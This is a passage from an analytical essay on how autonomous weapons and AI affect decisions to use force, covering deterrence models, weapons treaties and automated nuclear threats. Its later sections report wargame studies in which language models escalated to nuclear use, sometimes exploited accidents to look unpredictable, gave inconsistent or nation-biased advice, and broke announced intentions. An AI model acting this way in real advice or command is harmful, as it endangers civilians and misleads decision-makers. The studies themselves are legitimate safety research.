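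which means when q is below 0.8. Now let robots cut the cost of attacking to 45. The attack pays when q is below 0.9, so the United States must look more certain to intervene than before. If American robots then reduce the attacker's chance in a war with the United States from 40 to 20 per cent, the left side becomes 90 − 70q, and a q of about 0.64 is enough to deter.

The dissertation similarly recommends that the United States concentrate on technology that improves its chances of winning and lowers the cost of mobilisation, because both make its commitments to other countries more credible. It considers reducing the cost of fighting less useful for this purpose. A plausible reason is that a rival mainly wants to know whether American forces will turn up at all, and that depends more on the cost of mobilising them than on the cost of fighting.

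In this advice, the United States is the defender. After Venezuela and Iran, other governments may not see it that way, and a robot that raises America's chance of winning a defensive war could also raise its chance of winning one it starts. A model like this can show that an effect is possible and what it depends on, but not how large it is, because the payoffs are assumptions.

The dissertation also reports that robotic technology had no significant effect on Russian public support for a military intervention in a hypothetical scenario. Moral arguments had the most influence. This counts against the expectation that the public will drop its objections once machines do the fighting, and it agrees with the European experiments in which soldiers' safety hardly changed support for drone strikes. The result comes from a single scenario, though, and Russians who answered after the 2022 invasion,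 when criticising the army had become a crime, may have been guarded. A Russian leader may also need public support less than an American one does. In that case, robots could still make him more willing to use force by making victory likelier or cheaper, even if public opinion didn't change.

### Cheap attack and cheap defence

In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) argue that a government that replaces soldiers with machines will fight more often, because it will lose fewer of its own people and face less political backlash. They argue this even while assuming that autonomous weapons will comply with basic military ethics and kill no more civilians than human soldiers do, an assumption they call optimistic. Such a government will face less anger at home over a war of aggression against a much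 weaker country, and it will risk more small clashes with equals, any of which could escalate. More capable machines make this worse because they can replace more soldiers.

Much of this repeats what critics said about remotely flown drones, but autonomy could extend the argument to ground war. Drones have not spared governments the need for infantry, as Azerbaijan's 2,700 dead in 2020 show. Steering every ground vehicle by radio would take a huge number of operators, and the enemy could jam the network. Machines that could take and hold a town by themselves would let a government invade and occupy territory without losing soldiers, and invasion and occupation are where casualties have been highest. Such losses have restrained governments, but the argument made by Simmons-Edler and colleagues depends on a capability that nobody has demonstrated. They mention a robot ground vehicle, the Estonian-made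 THeMIS, that is already in Ukraine, but no army has yet occupied territory with machines alone.

They also expect victims of such wars to turn to terrorism and assassination, because they can no longer hurt the attacker on the battlefield. If leaders foresee this, R rises and offsets part of the reduction in L. The available evidence on drones does not support the prediction, since Schwartz and colleagues found less terrorism in countries with armed drone programmes. But those countries mostly used drones to hunt militants, not to replace an invading army.

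Their main remedy is to require a significant human presence on the battlefield and to use machines alongside soldiers. This would act on the threshold directly by keeping L above zero. It would also expose soldiers to danger partly so that their deaths will deter politicians, which is very hard to defend to the soldiers. Strawser's principle of unnecessary risk would forbid it unless it prevented enough extra wars, or terrible enough ones.

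The reply to Simmons-Edler and colleagues is that defenders can buy cheap machines too. In the model, if the target country's autonomous interceptors cut the effective drone's chance of success from one in two to one in five, the threshold rises from 50 to 125. Many autonomous weapons now in service are defensive. The ICRC lists guns that protect ships against incoming missiles and systems that protect vehicles, most of them supervised by a person who can intervene. Small states stand to gain most, because they are short of soldiers and any state can afford a computer that costs a few hundred dollars.

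Autonomous defences can deter an attacker only if the attacker knows about them beforehand. Satellites can photograph a row of tanks, but not the quality of targeting software, and a government that revealed how its software worked would help the enemy fool it. The attacker must also expect to lose more than it stands to gain. Ukraine's drones have inflicted heavy losses on advancing Russian forces for years, but Russia has kept attacking. Quadcopters that guard a border can also be used to attack across it. Whether autonomous weapons favour attack or defence overall probably depends on their range and mobility, and by that measure landmines are the most purely defensive.

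### Rules for weapons and rules for war

American policy does not ban autonomous weapons. Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires that they be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The revision also strengthened testing and review. Gerald Mako, in the Small Wars Journal article, complains that "appropriate" remains ambiguous, especially where jamming is heavy. A commander who chose the stretch of front line and the hour for an attack like the one near Bakhmut would have exercised some judgment, but the directive does not make clear whether that would be enough.

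The directive governs how American forces build and use these weapons, not whether a president uses force. Testing may raise the threshold slightly by delaying a weapon and making it more expensive. It may also lower the threshold, because leaders will more readily use a weapon they trust, and the public seems to mind autonomous weapons less when it believes they are accurate.

The ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that target people and those whose behaviour users cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. The treaty would restrict the targets of all other autonomous weapons, the duration, area and scale of their use, and their use near civilians. It would also require that a person be able to supervise them and switch them off. Its legal argument is that the laws of war require someone to judge each attack in its context. A commander who cannot know whom the weapon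 will strike would have to judge every possible strike in advance, but a person's status can change in seconds, for example when a soldier is wounded or surrenders.

Both attacks in Ukraine would break these rules. The Bakhmut quadcopters targeted soldiers, and the Zaporizhzhia drone flew into a city when no one could call it back. But Russia could have obeyed the new rules and still hit the petrol station, by sending a piloted drone or a missile aimed at fixed coordinates. In a case like this, the treaty would change the weapon used but not the decision to attack. Existing law already forbids attacks on civilian petrol stations.

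The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people could keep casualties a reason not to invade, because an army would still need soldiers, or at least remote operators, to clear and hold a town. The ban would do less to restrain the opening attack of a war, which typically targets radars, air defences, aircraft and ships. The ICRC would allow autonomous attacks on such objects within limits, although people are often inside them. Of its proposals, the limits on scale and area would probably do the most to discourage a surprise attack by thousands of drones.

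Castellanos-Jankiewicz notes that international criminal law generally requires intent, so a commander is unlikely to be prosecuted for an unforeseeable killing by a drone that no one was watching. He wants enforceable duties for states and liability for the companies that build the weapons. These measures would penalize reckless launches, but the penalties would seldom fall on the leader who orders a war.

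Governments had a chance to start on a treaty at a review conference in Geneva in November 2026. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, had asked in 2023 for new rules by 2026. In August they warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", according to The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* (2026). They meant the use of machines that target human beings, which Ukraine had already used two years earlier if Kokhanovskyy is telling the truth.

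The conference belonged to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), relaying the Guardian's account, reports that more than 100 states wanted new law and that seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. Russia objected through an all-night session that ended just before 5 a.m. on 21 November. CNA names the United States as another opponent. The members settled for a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations, and Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that talks will continue until 2028. On 3 December the ICRC's law blog published *Machines should not make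 life and death decisions*, which calls on states to revisit a specific ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

The states that wanted a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere without Russia or the United States, as other governments did with the ban on anti-personnel mines in 1997. Such a treaty would bind only its members. If they gave up weapons that a hostile neighbour kept, attacking them might become easier, which would lower the neighbour's threshold for using force. Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania reasoned this way about mines when they left the ban in 2025 and 2026, citing the threat from Russia, which had never joined it.

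## Automated decisions and escalation

President Trump in 2019 and one of Lin-Greenberg's wargame teams both decided to strike back after losing a drone, then changed their minds. A machine that selected a response and carried it out immediately might leave no time to reconsider.

Automation would not always increase the risk of escalation. Software does not get angry when a pilot is killed, and programmers could prevent it from using force in response to the loss of a drone. Restraint depends largely on how fast the machines act, how well each side understands the other's intentions, and whether a leader can still stop the machines.

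Speed matters because two automated systems can respond to each other many times before anyone notices. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading helped to wipe hundreds of billions of dollars off the American stock market within minutes, though prices recovered. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, discusses the fear of a military "flash war". Suppose two systems exchange attacks, and each replies after two seconds with an attack 10 per cent stronger than the last. After a minute the attacks are about 17 times as strong as the first. If each reply is 10 per cent weaker instead, they fall to about 4 per cent of the first attack's strength. Speed alone does not cause escalation, but it leaves people no time to correct a rule that makes a system overreact.

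Rivals also need to read each other's signals. A captain who turns a ship around may be offering a way out of a confrontation, but the offer fails if the other side misses it or mistakes it for a malfunction. The news site Breaking Defense describes a Hoover Institution wargame in which the United States and China both sent large uncrewed forces into the South China Sea. The article points out that remote control sharply limits what operators can perceive, even when the link works. Software that looks only for threats could miss a signal like the ship turning around.

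A leader may even deliberately give up the power to call off the machines, because a threat is easier to believe if nobody can withdraw it.

### RAND's wargame

RAND, an American research organisation, explored all three problems in a wargame and published the results as *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Yuna Wong, the report's first author, described the scenario in a RAND interview, *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). China had become the dominant power in the region, and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. All sides had AI and autonomous systems.

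Players could choose how much autonomy to give their systems, and they increased it to show resolve. Doing so also left them with less control over what happened next. The speed of the systems then led to escalation that nobody had intended.

Before the game, Wong and her colleagues had wondered whether robots might destroy one another without anyone caring. But the fighting went on to kill people, and Wong said that the first deaths "really raised the temperature". This fits Lin-Greenberg's finding that killing a crew provokes a stronger response than destroying a machine. It also suggests that his finding is only partly reassuring, because fast machines may kill someone before anyone has decided to take that risk.

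RAND also concluded that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones. One possible reason is that an enemy who attacks a crewed ship kills people and can expect a harsher reply.

A single game can show that a chain of events is possible, but not how likely it is. The people running it presumably had to decide how the imaginary machines would behave, and more cautious machines might have produced no escalation. RAND called the report exploratory and recommended further games.

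### A threat that nobody can withdraw

The economist Thomas Schelling compared nuclear crises to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can win, because the other driver then knows they must swerve to avoid a crash. Political scientists call this tying one's hands.

Nuclear threats between nuclear-armed states are hard to believe because carrying one out invites destruction in return. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, argue that a leader can make such a threat more believable by handing the launch decision to a computer, which does not take the consequences into account unless someone programs it to. The leader is never completely committed, since someone has to build the system, switch it on and leave it on.

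They tested the idea on the British public and on Members of Parliament (MPs), using a scenario set in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, and Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version Putin keeps the decision to launch, while in the other an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order.

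The table shows how answers to the automated threat differed from answers to Putin's personal one.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Estimated chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No difference (about 39% for both) |
| Support for defying the threat | Lower | No significant difference | 9 points lower |
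| Estimated chance of an accidental launch | 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

The first survey stated outright that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz dropped that sentence from the later two surveys because a real system might include an override. They also showed each MP both versions, in random order, to get more information from a small sample. MPs could therefore see which detail had changed, and this may have led some of them to answer differently.

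The MPs were more willing to give in to the automated threat even though they did not find it more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less certain of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or may have thought voters would more easily forgive them for backing down. If the second explanation is right, automated threats work partly by giving the other side an excuse to back down.

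The effects are modest, and a threat that works more often can still be more dangerous. In the first survey, between 42 and 47 per cent of people supported defying Russia, depending on the version. Suppose, for illustration, that NATO had a 47 per cent chance of defying Putin's personal threat and a 42 per cent chance of defying the automated one. If Putin would carry out his threat one time in ten and the computer would do so every time, automating the threat would raise the risk of a nuclear attack from 4.7 to 42 per cent. The computer might also fire by mistake when NATO had done nothing.

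An automated threat could also lower the threshold for starting a war. If Putin expected it to keep NATO out, he would expect to lose less from retaliation (R in the model) and might invade for a less valuable aim. Lin-Greenberg expects confrontations over drones to stay small, but an automated nuclear threat could make both invasion and escalation more likely.

In an essay about their results, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz point out that a government could also bluff about having such a system. Nobody would show an enemy the source code, so outsiders could hardly check whether the system existed. A bluff would avoid the risk of a computer starting a nuclear war, but a leader caught bluffing would find it harder to make the next threat believable.

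Automation did not make the public significantly more afraid of Russia or more willing to spend on defence than an equally explicit threat from Putin did. *Out of the Loop*, the 2025 version of the study, also included a vaguer threat that did not mention nuclear weapons. The automated threat raised both fear of Russia and support for military spending more than this vaguer threat did, so a government that used an automated threat could end up facing a better-armed opponent.

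### What Perimeter automated

The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, during the Cold War, and it may still exist in some form. Once activated, Perimeter used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked its communications link to the Soviet leadership. If the link was down, it passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker.

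Perimeter therefore automated the detection of an attack, the inference that the leaders were dead and the transfer of their authority, but not the decision to launch. The transfer of authority was less unusual than Perimeter's nickname suggests, because American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan also gave subordinates authority to use nuclear weapons in certain circumstances.

The Soviet Perimeter system was meant to guarantee retaliation if an American first strike killed the leadership. This could have made a crisis safer, because leaders who are sure of retaliation after their deaths have less reason to fire on an unconfirmed warning. Moscow also kept Perimeter secret during the Cold War, so it could not have worked as a commitment meant to make the other side back down, which the other side has to know about.

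The imaginary system in the British surveys is much more dangerous. It would fire when sensors reported a launch or an aircraft, before anything had exploded, and no official in a bunker could refuse to launch. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American missile attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the warning a computer error and did not pass it on. Perimeter would have had no explosion to detect that night, but a system that fired on sensor warnings alone might have started a nuclear war.

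### Language models in nuclear crises

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five off-the-shelf language models by putting them in charge of imaginary countries. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to get into arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

Two years later, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) found far more nuclear use. Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, had three newer models play games as the leaders of two rival nuclear powers, loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games. On every turn, both sides predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action at the same time. The action did not have to match the announcement,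 and the options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

The table gives the share of appearances in which each model reached a given level. Each model made 14 appearances, counting both sides of its game against itself.

| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of battlefield nuclear weapons, or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of all-out nuclear attack, or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
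| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

At least one side reached the first of these levels in 20 of the 21 games. Payne told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026) that the models were "sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold". However, he counted by the highest level each model reached. A model that threatened an all-out attack without firing anything would count as having passed the level for battlefield weapons, so the true rate of use may be lower.

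Only one of the three all-out attacks was deliberate, and Gemini launched it. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, but a random accident that Payne had built into the game escalated it to an all-out attack. After an accident, the rival saw the harsher action but not that it was unintended, so it could misread the accident as deliberate. The models sometimes tried to exploit their own accidents by looking unpredictable.

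GPT-5.2 escalated much further when the scenario had a deadline. It reached the level of battlefield nuclear weapons in all eight of its appearances with a deadline, compared with one of six without. The scenarios differed in other ways too, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference. Even so, a military that tested this model only in scenarios without a deadline would have thought it far more cautious than it was.

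Threats seldom worked, and opponents de-escalated only a quarter of the time after a nuclear-level action. Believable threats did not reliably prevent escalation either. A game between two copies of Claude that rated each other highly credible ended in a knockout after seven turns, whereas two equally credible copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling.

### Did the game make them escalate?

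None of Payne's models chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, and the rules gave them little reason to. The side that took the more escalatory action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. In one scenario, a rising power was also told that its opportunity might not come again. Real leaders can lose a province and still be glad to have avoided a nuclear war, but the rules offered no comparable reward.

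Dustin League and William Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, found that whether AI players use nuclear weapons can depend on the goal they are given. Their paper, *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), describes a border crisis between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, in which AI players set their own aims and wrote their own moves. The players carried out some nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. When League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. The players used nuclear weapons only when Red received the explicit aim of settling the dispute on its own terms.

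Each version was run only a few times, so this result is tentative. Payne's models also chose from a menu, so League and Dawson cannot tell whether the goals or the menu explain the difference between their results and his. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, changing each factor separately.

Another possible explanation is the models' training data. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point out that public writing on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than accepting defeat or ending a war. In public, governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and they keep their doubts for private meetings that are absent from the training data. This explanation is compatible with League and Dawson's, since a goal such as winning a dispute may lead a model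 to draw on the texts about threats and resolve.

The lack of real stakes in AI wargames is a weaker objection than it looks, because wargames with human players have no real stakes either, and League and Dawson note that games push people towards action too. But people at least know what a nuclear war would do to them. Tech Newsday's *AI war games show high rates of nuclear escalation* quotes the nuclear policy scholar Tong Zhao, who suspects that models "may not understand 'stakes' as humans perceive them".

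Models choose nuclear weapons much less often when they answer single questions than when they play a game. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues gave eight models 76 escalation scenarios, varying the country and the wording and asking each version five times. Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Threats were much more common. The share of answers that chose either a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models.

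These figures conflict with Payne's less than they seem to, because each game contains many decisions. His games averaged about 31 decisions, counting both sides. If each decision independently carried a 1.9 per cent chance of nuclear use, the highest rate Jensen's team found, 45 per cent of games would include at least one use. That is still far below Payne's 20 games in 21, so the rules, the goals or the growing hostility between the players probably added a good deal.

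### Are people more restrained?

Comparing Payne's models with human players in the same game would be a fairer test of how reckless they are than comparing them with real leaders. Leaders have not used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, but they did not play by his rules, and people might also have escalated under them. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with human players in 2024, using a crisis between the United States and China without nuclear options. Jensen and colleagues summarise the study as finding that the models could be more aggressive than national security experts and that their choices shifted when the scenario changed.

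The more recent results include a good deal of restraint. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended no escalation in 58 per cent of its answers to Jensen's team, and the models in League and Dawson's games twice found a way out of the crisis. But these results do not show that models are more restrained than people, because no people answered the same questions or played the same games.

Lin-Greenberg's survey would make a good test of whether machines show the same restraint as people when a drone is shot down. Researchers could give models the same scenarios and compare their choices with those of the officers and members of the public he surveyed. They would have to disguise the scenarios, because his results may be in a model's training data. League and Dawson found that AI players running France in a Napoleonic wargame always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever else had happened in the game.

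### Advice and command

All the nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea, seven of the nine, have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Leaders are therefore more likely to use an AI model for advice in a nuclear crisis than to let it decide, and they can ignore that advice. But officers do not always check a machine's advice carefully, and a model that drafts the options can influence the decision even when a person makes it.

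A model's advice may also depend on which country it is advising. The eight models in the benchmark chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in an average of 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. This gap may reflect the two countries' different doctrines and enemies rather than bias.

An informal test of a newer model is harder to explain that way. In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) asked models whether to destroy a missile battery about to kill 1,000 civilians on their own side if the strike would kill 1,000 on the other side. Claude Sonnet 5.5 attacked in 27 of 32 runs when the civilians on the other side were Iranian and in none of 32 when they were American. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern. A blogger's test of one dilemma is weak evidence, but it suggests that the threshold for using force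 could change when a ministry switches from one version of a model to another.

Militaries may also use models to play out a crisis in advance. Matlin (2026), in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, warns that a model that judges the moves in such a game also determines what happens next, so it can escalate the conflict even if the players are cautious. He argues that no such game should inform policy without a safety case that outsiders can audit.

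Even a single model may give different answers to the same question. In the benchmark, the answer was the same in all five runs for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. On 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and something milder in others. An official who already wanted to threaten a nuclear attack could keep asking until the model recommended it.
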